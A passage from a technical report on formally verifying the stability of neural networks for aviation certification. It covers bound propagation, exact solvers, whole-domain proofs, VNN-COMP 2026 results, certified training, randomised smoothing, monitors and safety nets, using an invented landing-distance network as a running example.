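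| Method | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 | 2 |
| Linear bounds | −0.5 | 2 |
| True range | 0 | 2 |

One switching unit adds 0.5 to the range. In a deep network, each layer adds its own excess to the excess from the layer before, so the final range can be too wide to use even if the network is very stable.

Tools differ in how they choose the lines and in which direction they work. Ducoffe compares the two directions. Working forward from the inputs takes about as much computation as running the network, but gives less accurate bounds and scales badly to large images. Working backward from the output is more accurate and takes at best about as much computation as calculating a gradient, but it requires bounds on the inner layers first and works poorly with large outputs. CROWN, the best-known family of linear-bound methods, has a version that adjusts the slopes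 of the lines to tighten the final result.

### Splitting the region and solving exactly

Loose bounds tighten as the region shrinks. Halving the range of each input in the first example gives four boxes around (1, 0). Intervals limit the output to between −0.1 and 0.3 in the two boxes where x₂ is positive, and to between −0.3 and 0.1 in the other two. Together, the four boxes prove that the output stays within ±0.3, which is just enough to prove stability because the definition covers only input changes strictly smaller than 0.1. Sixteen boxes give ±0.25 and 64 give ±0.225, so the bounds approach the true ±0.2, but slowly for the work involved.

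The verifier can also split on the sign of a unit's input. Over the larger square, this gives the cases x₁ ≥ x₂, where f = 2x₂, and x₁ < x₂, where f = x₁ + x₂. Both formulas range from 0 to 2, so a single split removes all the excess. Most leading tools use branch and bound, which computes a bound for each region and splits any region whose bound doesn't prove the property, until every part is proved or one yields a counterexample.

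Exact methods hand the case distinctions to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, a ReLU unit with input h between l and u (where l is negative and u positive) and output z becomes four inequalities and a switch b that is either 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ ub, z ≤ h − l(1 − b)

The constraints force z = h when b = 1 and z = 0 when b = 0. The rest of the network is already linear, so the solver can search for the inputs and switch settings that give the largest output change. SMT constraint solvers work similarly but treat the ReLU as a logical rule. In either case, n units that can switch allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, over a billion for n = 30. Solvers discard most combinations without examining them, but they are not guaranteed to discard enough. Tight bounds help here too, since they can show that a unit cannot switch within the region and so needs no b.

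A verification method is sound if it never declares a region safe when the region contains a violation. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. One pass of interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, and it failed to prove 0.3 because of this limitation, not because of a fault in the network. Mixed-integer programming is sound and complete for ReLU networks, at least if the solver's arithmetic is exact.

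Soundness is essential for a safety argument because an unsound tool can report that a property holds when it is violated. Completeness is useful but not essential, since an incomplete tool only leaves the developer with extra work on the regions it couldn't settle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes an unsound tool, SobolBox. It samples inputs, searches further from those that gave the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if no output it found breaks the limit. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", and an applicant should present them as test results.

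### From one point to the whole domain

The proof around (1, 0) is local, meaning that it covers one chosen input and every reading within 0.1 of it. Most published proofs are local. A developer can repeat a local proof around thousands of recorded landings, but the inputs in the gaps between them remain unproven. In the eight-parameter ODD that takes 10⁸ boxes to fill, proofs around 3,000 landings would cover at most 0.003 per cent of the space.

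One way to close the gaps is to divide the ODD into cells that touch. For each cell, the verifier bounds the output over the cell and over a larger copy that extends δ further on every side. If every output in the larger copy differs by less than ε from every output in the cell, the model is stable for every x in that cell, because any x′ within δ of x lies in the larger copy. Neighbouring copies overlap, so the proof also covers pairs of points on opposite sides of a border.

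This method is stricter than the definition because it compares points that are further apart than δ. If a cell is w wide and the model is roughly linear across it, the tolerance has to exceed the true worst change by a factor of about 1 + w/δ. At the fast corner of the landing ODD, the tolerance is 128 metres and even a perfect model shifts by 108 metres. That leaves a margin of 18 per cent, so cells one-sixth as wide as the sensor errors are narrow enough. Covering the ODD then takes 120 × 80 = 9,600 cells, compared with 70 boxes for a full sweep of tests. At a hundredth of a second per cell, the proof would take about a minute and a half.

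The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that each input's range is 20 times the sensor error and that each cell takes a hundredth of a second.

| Inputs | Cells as wide as the sensor error | Time | Cells one-sixth as wide | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 4 seconds | 14,400 | 2.4 minutes |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 9 hours | 25 billion | 8 years |
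| 8 | 26 billion | 8 years | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ | 14 million years |

Branch and bound can do much better than these uniform grids because it uses large cells where the model is nearly flat or the tolerance is loose, but it cannot eliminate the exponential growth. Loosening the tolerance also helps more than using a faster computer. With five inputs, a grid of narrow cells needs almost 8,000 times as many cells as a grid of wide ones.

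#### Two copies of the network

The alternative is to verify two copies of the network together, one with input x and the other with input x′, where the inputs differ by at most δ. The verifier checks whether the two outputs can differ by ε or more. A single query covers every such pair in the ODD and matches the definition of stability directly. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) described this encoding for an early SMT verifier called Reluplex, and explained why it is much harder than a local proof. Around a single point, many ReLU units can't switch, so the verifier can treat them as linear. Over a large domain, most units can switch, and the second copy doubles the number of units.

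A verifier can prove a much tighter bound by tracking the differences between the copies than by bounding each copy separately. For the small network over the square from 0 to 1, each copy's output ranges from 0 to 2, so separate bounds allow a difference of up to 2. A verifier that tracks the differences can instead show that if each input changes by less than 0.1, the input of each hidden unit changes by less than 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so each unit's output also changes by less than 0.2, and f changes by less than 0.4.

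Formulas do better again. Any change in a ReLU's input passes through multiplied by some factor k between 0 and 1. If the inputs change by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the output changes by

k₁(Δ₁ + Δ₂) − k₂(Δ₁ − Δ₂)

which always stays below 0.2. That proves a tolerance of 0.3 at every possible input, with no cells at all. A deep network won't yield so easily, because its many unknown factors multiply and the bound grows with each layer.

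*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) built this idea into a verifier by adding variables for the difference between the copies at every hidden unit, where earlier encodings had linked only their inputs and outputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, do the same with zonotopes. Their main difficulty was describing the pairs of inputs. If both copies share all their error terms, the inputs can never differ. If they share none, the verifier forgets that the inputs are close. The solution is to share most of the range and leave each copy a small part of its own. For the landing network's airspeed, which runs from 60 to 80 m/s with δ = 1, that would be

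v = 70 + 9.5e₀ + 0.5e₁ and v′ = 70 + 9.5e₀ + 0.5e₂

where each e lies between −1 and 1. These formulas produce exactly the pairs of airspeeds that lie inside the ODD and differ by at most 1 m/s.

A classifier cannot give the same label to every pair of nearby inputs across its whole domain, because some pairs lie on opposite sides of a boundary between labels. Athavale and colleagues therefore require two nearby inputs to receive the same label only if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold for both, which in effect lets the network abstain when it is unsure. Under an earlier version of the requirement, which applied even if only one of the two answers was confident, networks failed merely for becoming unsure. The researchers report that the previous state of the art handled networks with 15 ReLU units. Their tool handles networks as wide as 500 units or as deep as six layers of 50,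 with up to 561 inputs. That is a large advance, but these networks are still tiny by the standards of computer vision.

### Proofs about aviation networks

Three sets of results involve networks designed for aircraft.

| Networks | Size | Property | Proved | Violated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 45 networks of 300 units, 5 inputs | Ten requirements over regions of input | 139 of 186 | 47 of 186 | Under 116 seconds each |
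| Collins remaining useful life | 3 networks, 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, 400 to 800 inputs | Robustness, monotonicity and output range | 45 of 62 | 17 of 62 | Limits averaging under 6 minutes |
| Airbus loads to stress | Two hidden layers (165 units), 216 inputs, 81 outputs | Local stability at 1,000 points | About half | About 45% | No figures published |

#### ACAS Xu

In the version of ACAS Xu that EASA included in the MLEAP project, the network's task is to reproduce a set of lookup tables. The networks that verification researchers use take five measurements of the encounter and score five possible turn advisories. Each of the ten requirements specifies a region of those inputs and a condition that the scores must meet there. Four requirements apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

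When researchers first attempted these checks in 2017, each took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 checks within the time limit. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 checks, all of them proofs. Speed still varies greatly between tools. PyRAT finished one of those checks in 2 seconds, while another tool, ACT, took 99 seconds.

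These results go beyond local proof because the regions can be far larger than a sensor error. The ten requirements concern which advisory the network favours, or how it scores one, not how much its output changes within δ. The results show that verifiers can handle networks of this size, but a developer who wants evidence for LM-12 would have to write a separate stability property.

#### ForMuLA and the Collins networks

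ForMuLA, the joint study of formal methods that EASA and Collins Aerospace published in 2023, is the closest a regulator has come to trying such proofs. The results that outsiders can reproduce come from networks that Collins contributed to the competition, where it cited the study. These networks estimate the remaining useful life of a component, such as a bearing, from a series of sensor readings. The robustness checks test whether the estimate stays within limits when some readings change by 5 to 40 per cent. Other checks test whether the estimate moves in the right direction when a reading changes, or whether it stays in an expected range for given ranges of input.

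Ladner and colleagues report that seven tools settled all 62 checks, which suggests this benchmark is easy. One reason is that the robustness checks change only 2 to 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs at a time. A faulty sensor might well affect so few readings, but ordinary noise affects all of them, so these proofs don't cover it.

#### The Airbus surrogate models

Airbus studied research prototypes that predict stresses in an aircraft's structure from the loads on it, faster than the calculation they would replace. Ducoffe's team checked local stability at 1,000 test points with three methods in sequence. A gradient-guided search first removed the points where it found a counterexample. CROWN then proved stability at as many of the remaining points as it could, and a mixed-integer solver checked the few still undecided. Each method is slower than the one before but has fewer points to check.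 Ducoffe reports that the sequence reduced computing time significantly but gives no figures.

About 45 per cent of the points were unstable, and the search had already found all of them. This is encouraging for teams that can only search, although the result comes from a single small type of network. A separate slide gives the share of stable points as about 40 per cent, which does not quite fit with 45 per cent unstable and may refer to other models.

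The poor result is partly due to a strict criterion: a point passes only if all 81 outputs stay within their limits. Most outputs did so easily, and about 40 per cent caused the failures. Reporting results by output, like reporting them by region of the ODD, shows the developer where to look for problems. A proof for a single output may still be useful if the safety assessment depends on that output alone.

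### The scale of verification in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers, best shows what the tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 benchmarks and 3,373 checks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 checks, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

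The average conceals large differences. The table shows the winner's results on benchmarks of several kinds.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier, pixel changes | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small-image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
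| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | Not stated | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard its stability is to prove. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every VGG16 check and only 62 per cent of the transformer checks. This is probably because many VGG16 checks change few pixels, or change them very little, so most units cannot switch on or off and the network is close to linear over the region. Transformers contain other nonlinear operations, which are harder to enclose between lines. Developers should therefore find out whether a proof is feasible by trying it with the real δ, rather than judging by the size of the network.

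The percentages don't predict success on a typical network either. For several benchmarks the designers made the set harder by removing checks that a simple method could prove, but each team can tune its tool for the competition. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs one search and one round of linear bounds, settled 1,551 checks, or 46 per cent. An engineer without special expertise could expect to match that. The more elaborate methods add roughly the difference between 46 and 94 per cent.

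### Images, weather and viewing angle

In 2023 Durand and colleagues wrote that formal verifiers were slow, limited to small ReLU networks and unable to scale to real aerospace models. Part of that is now out of date, given the competition results. They also wrote that most methods consider independent noise on each pixel, which fails to capture changes such as brightness or scaling, and this criticism has held up better.

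A uniform change in brightness is fairly easy to include in a proof, because it is one extra input that the network adds to every pixel. A turn of the camera is much harder because it moves edges across the image. One competition benchmark, MetaRoom, handles camera movement by calculating the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during a small movement, then verifying every image between those limits. The winner settled 99 of 100 checks, 93 of them with proofs. But the movements are tiny, such as a turn of 0.00025 degrees, which is 1/200 of the one-pixel turn in the earlier image example. The pixel limits also include many images that no camera movement would produce, and this excess grows with the angle.

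A more promising approach adds a second network that generates the model's input image. This network stands in for R(p), the image that the camera would record under conditions p, and the verifier treats the two networks as one. A benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing system has four inputs: the distance from the centreline, the heading error, and two variables for changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 of its checks, 59 of them by proof. With so few inputs, the developer can divide the whole range of positions and headings into cells, which would be infeasible with thousands of pixels.

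The proof then covers only the images that the second network can generate, so it excludes a wet taxiway at dusk if the network never learned to generate one. The variables for the surroundings have no units, so nobody can tell how much fog or glare their values represent. None of the benchmarks the organisers describe checks a model against a measured amount of fog, rain or snow. To assess how models handle weather, developers still depend on tests with real and simulated images.

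Network size is another reason that stability has not yet been proved for large detectors. Collins also supplied a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, and allowed an hour for each of its six checks. Four tools settled all six, every time by finding a counterexample, so the tools can search a network of that size, but nobody has yet shown that they can prove anything about it.

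### Time-outs and wrong answers

A time-out leaves a region unverified, and time-outs tend to occur in regions where many units can switch or the output comes close to its limit. A developer who reports only "94 per cent proved" may therefore be leaving out the most dangerous part of the ODD. Longer runs help only up to a point. Before the competition, one of the organisers gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks on classifiers specially trained to make proofs easier. It timed out on 5 per cent of the checks, and on 14 per cent for the worst network. Each unverified region needs to be split further, checked with another tool, or given targeted tests that put a statistical limit on the violation rate.

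Verifiers also contain ordinary software bugs. The 2026 organisers count the following wrong answers, a figure that includes missing or invalid counterexamples.

| Tool | Checks settled | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

Agate's developer traces many of its errors to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Such errors are harmless because running the network exposes them at once. A false proof is much worse because there is nothing to run, and the organisers can normally detect one only if another tool finds a counterexample to the same check. ACT, for instance, claimed to prove all 200 vision transformer checks, 77 more than the winner. No tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the checks for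 which a strong search could find one, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so its 200 proofs deserve some suspicion.

Two benchmarks address this problem by including checks with known answers. One turns logic puzzles with known solutions into networks. The other hides counterexamples where the usual searches are unlikely to find them. The winner's only wrong answer came from this second set. An applicant can do the same by planting a few known violations in a copy of the model and confirming that the verifier does not report them as safe. Running a second tool that shares no code with the first also makes sense. Rounding differences between the verifier and the deployed network are another source of error, even when both programs are correct.

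Two researchers had an AI coding assistant write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the competition without a wrong answer. Its record is better than that of several tools with years of development behind them, but a single competition gives certification authorities little evidence about software that is supposed to detect other software's mistakes. It would be better for verifiers to write out each proof in a form that a small, separate program can check, which the organisers regard as a longer-term goal. Athavale and colleagues have taken a step in this direction by checking the central parts of their method's soundness proof in Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical arguments, though this doesn't cover the code that implements the method.

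### Whether formal methods are still local

EASA wrote in 2024 that formal methods appeared limited to local evaluations. This fairly described practice, and still does for camera models, but it understated what the methods could do. The encoding with two copies dates from 2017, and the ACAS Xu requirements had long covered wide regions.

Later work has weakened it further for small networks. The control-system benchmark in the 2026 competition requires a property to hold everywhere in a bounded set of states with two to six dimensions, and three tools settled all 12 of its checks. The competition also adopted a new format in which a property can refer to several networks, or to the same network several times. The old format could not express a requirement about two nearby inputs. Two new benchmarks built on the ACAS Xu networks exist only in the new format, and the winner settled all 100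 of their checks, 46 with proofs and 54 with counterexamples. The organisers have not yet published descriptions of these benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the input space they cover.

For a network like the landing one, with a few numerical inputs and a few hundred units, a developer can now reasonably attempt a stability proof over the whole ODD, and a reviewer can ask why there isn't one. Such a proof would provide the coverage that LM-16 calls for more directly than any number of tests. With eight or more inputs, whether the proof succeeds depends on how much margin the tolerance leaves. For a vision model, a developer can prove stability only around selected images or over the few conditions that an image-drawing network represents, and has to cover the rest of the ODD by testing.

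## What to do when a model fails the check

The invented landing network failed at the fast corner of its ODD, where a small change in the readings moved its output by 139 metres, more than the tolerance of 128. The fault could be in the model, the data, the requirement or the ODD. Retraining with a stricter procedure helps only if the fault is in the model, and the wrong remedy can reduce accuracy without making the model stable.

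### Finding the cause

| Cause | What the results look like | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Even accurate models fail, always in the same places | Apply the check to the correct answers |
| Data | Violations cluster where examples are few or mislabelled, and retrained models disagree there | Count and inspect the nearest examples |
| Model | Violations also occur among plentiful, correct examples, and retrained models fail in the same places | Change the architecture or training method and keep the data |
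| ODD | The failing inputs cannot occur in service, or identical inputs have different correct answers | Ask specialists to review the inputs and look for a missing parameter |

The requirement is the quickest possible cause to check. At the fast corner, the correct distance shifts by at most 108 metres, so an accurate model would pass. The ODD is probably not at fault either, because an airspeed of 80 m/s with a 5 m/s tailwind can occur in service. The five retrained networks disagreed far more at this corner than at an ordinary landing, which suggests that the training set contains too few fast landings. The team should count the recorded landings near the corner, and collect more if necessary, before it changes the training method.

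A missing ODD parameter can look like a bad label. Suppose two landings have the same airspeed and headwind, but one took 300 metres longer. The record may be wrong, or that aircraft may have had worn brakes. A network flexible enough to fit such large differences between nearly identical inputs will be unstable there. Deleting the longer landings would make the network stable, but it would then predict too short a landing distance for every aircraft with worn brakes.

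### Training a more stable model

**Adding noise** is the remedy that lengthens training least, by almost nothing. Each time the software uses a landing for training, it shifts the recorded airspeed and headwind by new random errors no larger than the sensor errors. If the recorded distance stays the same, the network learns an average over neighbouring conditions, which removes narrow spikes but can also flatten real slopes near the edge of the ODD. Where a formula gives the correct distance, the team can avoid this flattening by recalculating the distance for the shifted inputs. With many inputs, random errors rarely combine in the worst direction, so the worst case may hardly improve.

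**A gradient penalty** acts on the slope directly. Let G(x) be the sum of the absolute slopes of the output, with each input in units of its own sensor error, so that G(x) approximates the largest output change within δ. The training loss becomes

loss + λ · max(0, G(x) − G₀)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and G₀ is the steepest slope that escapes it. The correct distance has a G of 106 metres at the fast corner, so the team might set G₀ to 115 there. With G₀ = 0, the penalty would push the network to underestimate how much a tailwind lengthens a landing. The software has to differentiate the slope itself, which can double or triple the time per training step. The penalty also acts only at the training points, so a jump between them can survive.

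**Adversarial training** searches for the worst perturbation at every step and trains on it. It chooses the weights that minimise the average, over the training examples, of

max loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < δ

A ten-step search makes training take about 11 times as much computation. For the landing network, y must be the correct distance at x′, because using the distance at x would penalise the network for reflecting the real effect of a change in wind. The trained model is often much more stable, but its stability is not proven. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that we can only say that a specific search found no failure, and that stronger searches later defeated many such defences.

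**Certified training** replaces the search with interval propagation, the simplest of the proof methods. At each step it passes a whole box of inputs through the network and lowers the loss at the worst output the intervals allow. One leading method, MTL-IBP, combines this with adversarial training:

w × (loss at the interval bound) + (1 − w) × (loss at the worst input found)

A larger weight w makes the network easier to prove stable but usually less accurate. Intervals give loose bounds, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that methods based on them currently give the best results. This is probably because the network adapts during training until its intervals are tight. The network can also adapt too far, and Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier certified method, based on a different kind of bound, that regularised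 networks so heavily that many of their weights became zero.

**A built-in Lipschitz limit** caps how much a change in the input can change the output. If layer i can multiply a change by at most Lᵢ, the whole network can multiply it by at most L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × …, since ReLU units never enlarge a change. The software rescales the weights after each training step to keep every layer within its limit. The product can greatly overestimate the network's true constant. In the two-hidden-unit network from the interval propagation example, each layer has a limit of 2, so the product is 4, but the true constant is 2. Cohen and colleagues note that such bounds tend to be very loose for expressive networks.

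Choosing the right output can make a built-in limit practical. No single limit on the landing distance suits the whole ODD, because the tolerance is 78 metres at the slow end and the correct slope is 106 metres at the fast end. But the square root of the distance equals (v − w)/2, so one sensor error in each input changes it by at most 1.25 anywhere in the ODD. Suppose the network estimates the root and conventional software squares it. If the estimates are roughly right, any limit between 1.25 and about 1.47 then lets the network follow the correct answer and keeps the distance within tolerance throughout the ODD.

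### What stability costs in accuracy

Stability and accuracy do not conflict in principle for the landing network, because an accurate network would pass its check. They can conflict for classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a theorem that, for some kinds of data, every stable classifier has to ignore useful information.

Suppose an image contains 100 faint clues to whether it shows a runway. Each clue averages 0.2 if it does and −0.2 if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of all 100 gives the right answer 98 per cent of the time. But shifting every clue by 0.4 towards the wrong answer, which is small compared with their normal variation, makes the average wrong 98 per cent of the time. A classifier that has to withstand such shifts must rely on stronger clues, even if these are right only 90 per cent of the time. Independent sensor noise would almost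 never push all 100 clues the same way, but a calibration error might. A team that bases its perturbations on real sensor errors may therefore give up less accuracy than one that allows for every change smaller than δ.

Kaulen and colleagues measured how much certified training reduces ordinary accuracy on small images. They automatically searched each method's training settings and found a range of compromises between ordinary accuracy and provable stability. The table shows some of the best.

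| Images | Largest change per pixel (brightness levels) | Method | Correct | Correct and provably stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 255 | SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 255 | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | SABR | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | Intervals only | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 of 255 | SABR | 42.1% | 27.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 of 255 | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% |

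SABR propagates intervals only for a smaller box around the worst input found. With ordinary training, Jordan's small network classified 94 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but provable stability seems to lower accuracy by about 12 percentage points for perturbations of two brightness levels and by nearly 40 for perturbations of eight. Kaulen and colleagues find that progress at the larger perturbation has stalled and that the oldest method is still competitive.

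Newer methods mostly shift the balance between ordinary accuracy and provable stability. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares two methods, CC-DIST and AD-CERT, in which a network learns partly by imitating another. CC-DIST scores an average of 1.69 points higher than AD-CERT in ordinary accuracy but 3.52 points lower in provable stability.

The proofs also take a lot of computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,585 hours to verify the SABR networks for two brightness levels. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours without changing which compromises were best. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the proposer of a benchmark built from such networks warns that better training has limited practical value if nobody can complete the proofs with a reasonable amount of computation.

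A team that compares remedies also needs several training runs of each. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For one perturbation size, a verifier proved stability on an average of 54 per cent of the test inputs, with a standard deviation of 29 points. The largest gains claimed in the 11 papers that Le and Cao surveyed were between 2 and 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

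The 29-point figure partly reflects the choice of perturbation. The average share fell from 82 to 22 per cent when the perturbation grew by a third, so networks with only slightly different margins could get very different scores. On photographs of frost on Mars, the standard deviation was at most 12 points. These networks had ordinary training, and certified training may give more consistent results. Even so, a 5-point gain from a single run of each method is weak evidence that one remedy is better.

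### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier more stable without limiting its architecture. The software adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy with the original model f, and returns the most frequent label. The noise is Gaussian (normally distributed) with standard deviation σ in every input. If f gives the most likely label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed label stays the same for every perturbation smaller than

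R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Size here means the square root of the summed squared changes. For σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.125 × 4.652 ≈ 0.58.

The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs. Among all models that give the label with probability p_A at x, the least stable has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. With two labels, moving the input by a distance r lowers that model's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stays above a half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks far too large for a verifier to handle.

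A radius of 0.58 is small for a large image. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, it corresponds to 148 levels. Spread over the million pixels of the earlier example, that is 0.15 levels per pixel, compared with 2 levels for the camera's noise. To cover that noise with the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 3.4, more than three times the full brightness range. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, but the strongest noise in their summary of results on ordinary photographs has a σ of 1.0.

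The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. The software estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. With a failure probability η of 0.001, 990 matching labels from 1,000 copies give a radius of 0.49, and 99,000 from 100,000 give 0.57. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed 0.95. If a team certifies 3,000 images this way, the expected number of wrong radii is at most three.

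| Noise σ | Correct | Radius | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These results are for a ResNet-50 trained on noisy photographs. The same architecture is about 76 per cent accurate with ordinary training, so even the mildest noise lowers accuracy by about 9 points. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Predicting a label from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the software abstained on 12 per cent of the photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 per cent.

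Smoothing works better for models that predict labels than for models that predict distances. Cohen and colleagues mention a related result for averaged functions with values between 0 and 1, which limits their slope to about 0.4/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The landing distances span 1,300 metres, so if σ equals the size of a sensor error, the result guarantees only that an error of that size changes the averaged output by no more than 520 metres, which is several times the tolerance.

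### Repairing an unstable learning algorithm

If retrained models disagree too much, the team should first add data where they disagree most and check the labels there. Stronger regularisation also helps. In the bound for the kernel method, doubling the regularisation stabilises the algorithm as much as doubling the number of examples, but strong regularisation made that model's prediction for the fastest landing far too short.

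Averaging several models reduces the part of the error that differs between them. If each of n models has an error with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the error of the average has standard deviation

s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

For s = 10 metres, ρ = 0.2 and five models, this is 10 × √(1.8/5) = 6 metres. Twenty models would reduce it to 4.9 metres, but no number of models could reduce it below 4.5 metres, because the models share that part of the error. Comparing the models can't reveal the shared part.

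At the fast corner, the five retrained networks average 1,790 metres, which is 16 metres short of the correct distance. The worst single network was 64 metres short. If only the seed differs, averaging five networks lowers the spread between repeated training runs from 38 to about 17 metres.

Averaging the outputs of five networks takes five times the computation and memory of a single network in operation, and a verifier has to handle all five together. However, the average can't change by more than the average of the five changes, so if every network passes the stability check with the same tolerance, the ensemble passes too, without a separate proof.

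### Restricting and monitoring the model

Narrowing the ODD is legitimate if the operation can keep to the new limits. Excluding ground speeds above 80 m/s would remove the fast corner and about 3 per cent of landings. But the system measures ground speed only to within 2.5 m/s, so it has to reject readings above 77.5 m/s to enforce that limit, which raises the share of landings excluded to about 7 per cent. The excluded landings are also the ones that need the longest runway and for which crews would most want an estimate. After narrowing the ODD, the team has to repeat the stability check at the new edge.

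A runtime monitor checks each input or output during operation and can withhold the answer. It might test whether the readings are inside the ODD, whether the members of an ensemble disagree, or whether the output has jumped since the last reading. If the network has two inputs, the monitor can also run it at the four corners of the box of sensor errors and reject the answer if the output changes by ε or more. This takes five evaluations instead of one and can still miss a spike inside the box.

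Monitors also make errors. If 100 of 100,000 landings involve a violation, a monitor that catches 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other landings gives 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so crews might soon ignore it.

In his master's thesis, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) considers monitors for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. He notes that simple detectors often give familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapping scores. He also asks whether a detector should reject corner cases, meaning new combinations of familiar features. He suggests withholding some combinations from training to see how the system handles them.

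EASA's *Concept Paper* covers safety risk mitigation and AI assurance in separate sections, so a monitor is best presented as an addition to the evidence for LM-12, not a substitute for it.

### Safety nets

A safety net switches to conventional software wherever a neural network is known to be wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built one for simplified versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. The system's advisories come from lookup tables that would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while one current flight management computer has 512 MB. Small neural networks can replace most of the tables, but they make mistakes.

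The researchers compared the networks with the table at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever they differed. In operation, the software looks in this list of corrections first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

| | Horizontal advisories | Vertical advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share of points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
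| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems answered in under 0.1 milliseconds on a workstation, and ACAS X needs one answer per second. The combined system is correct at every grid point no matter how poor the network is, because a worse network only needs a longer list. But the horizontal version fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS X would have about 10,000 times as many states in each part.

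They list LM-12 among the objectives that the exhaustive comparison addresses. The comparison is convincing evidence of correctness at the grid points, but not of stability between them. The software rounds each reading to the nearest grid point, and at long range the points are up to 8,000 feet apart. A tiny change near the midpoint between two points can therefore switch the advisory, whereas the original tables interpolate. A 2021 version of the safety net proved agreement over continuous boxes, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Even full agreement would not make the system stable, because the system would reproduce every jump in the table.

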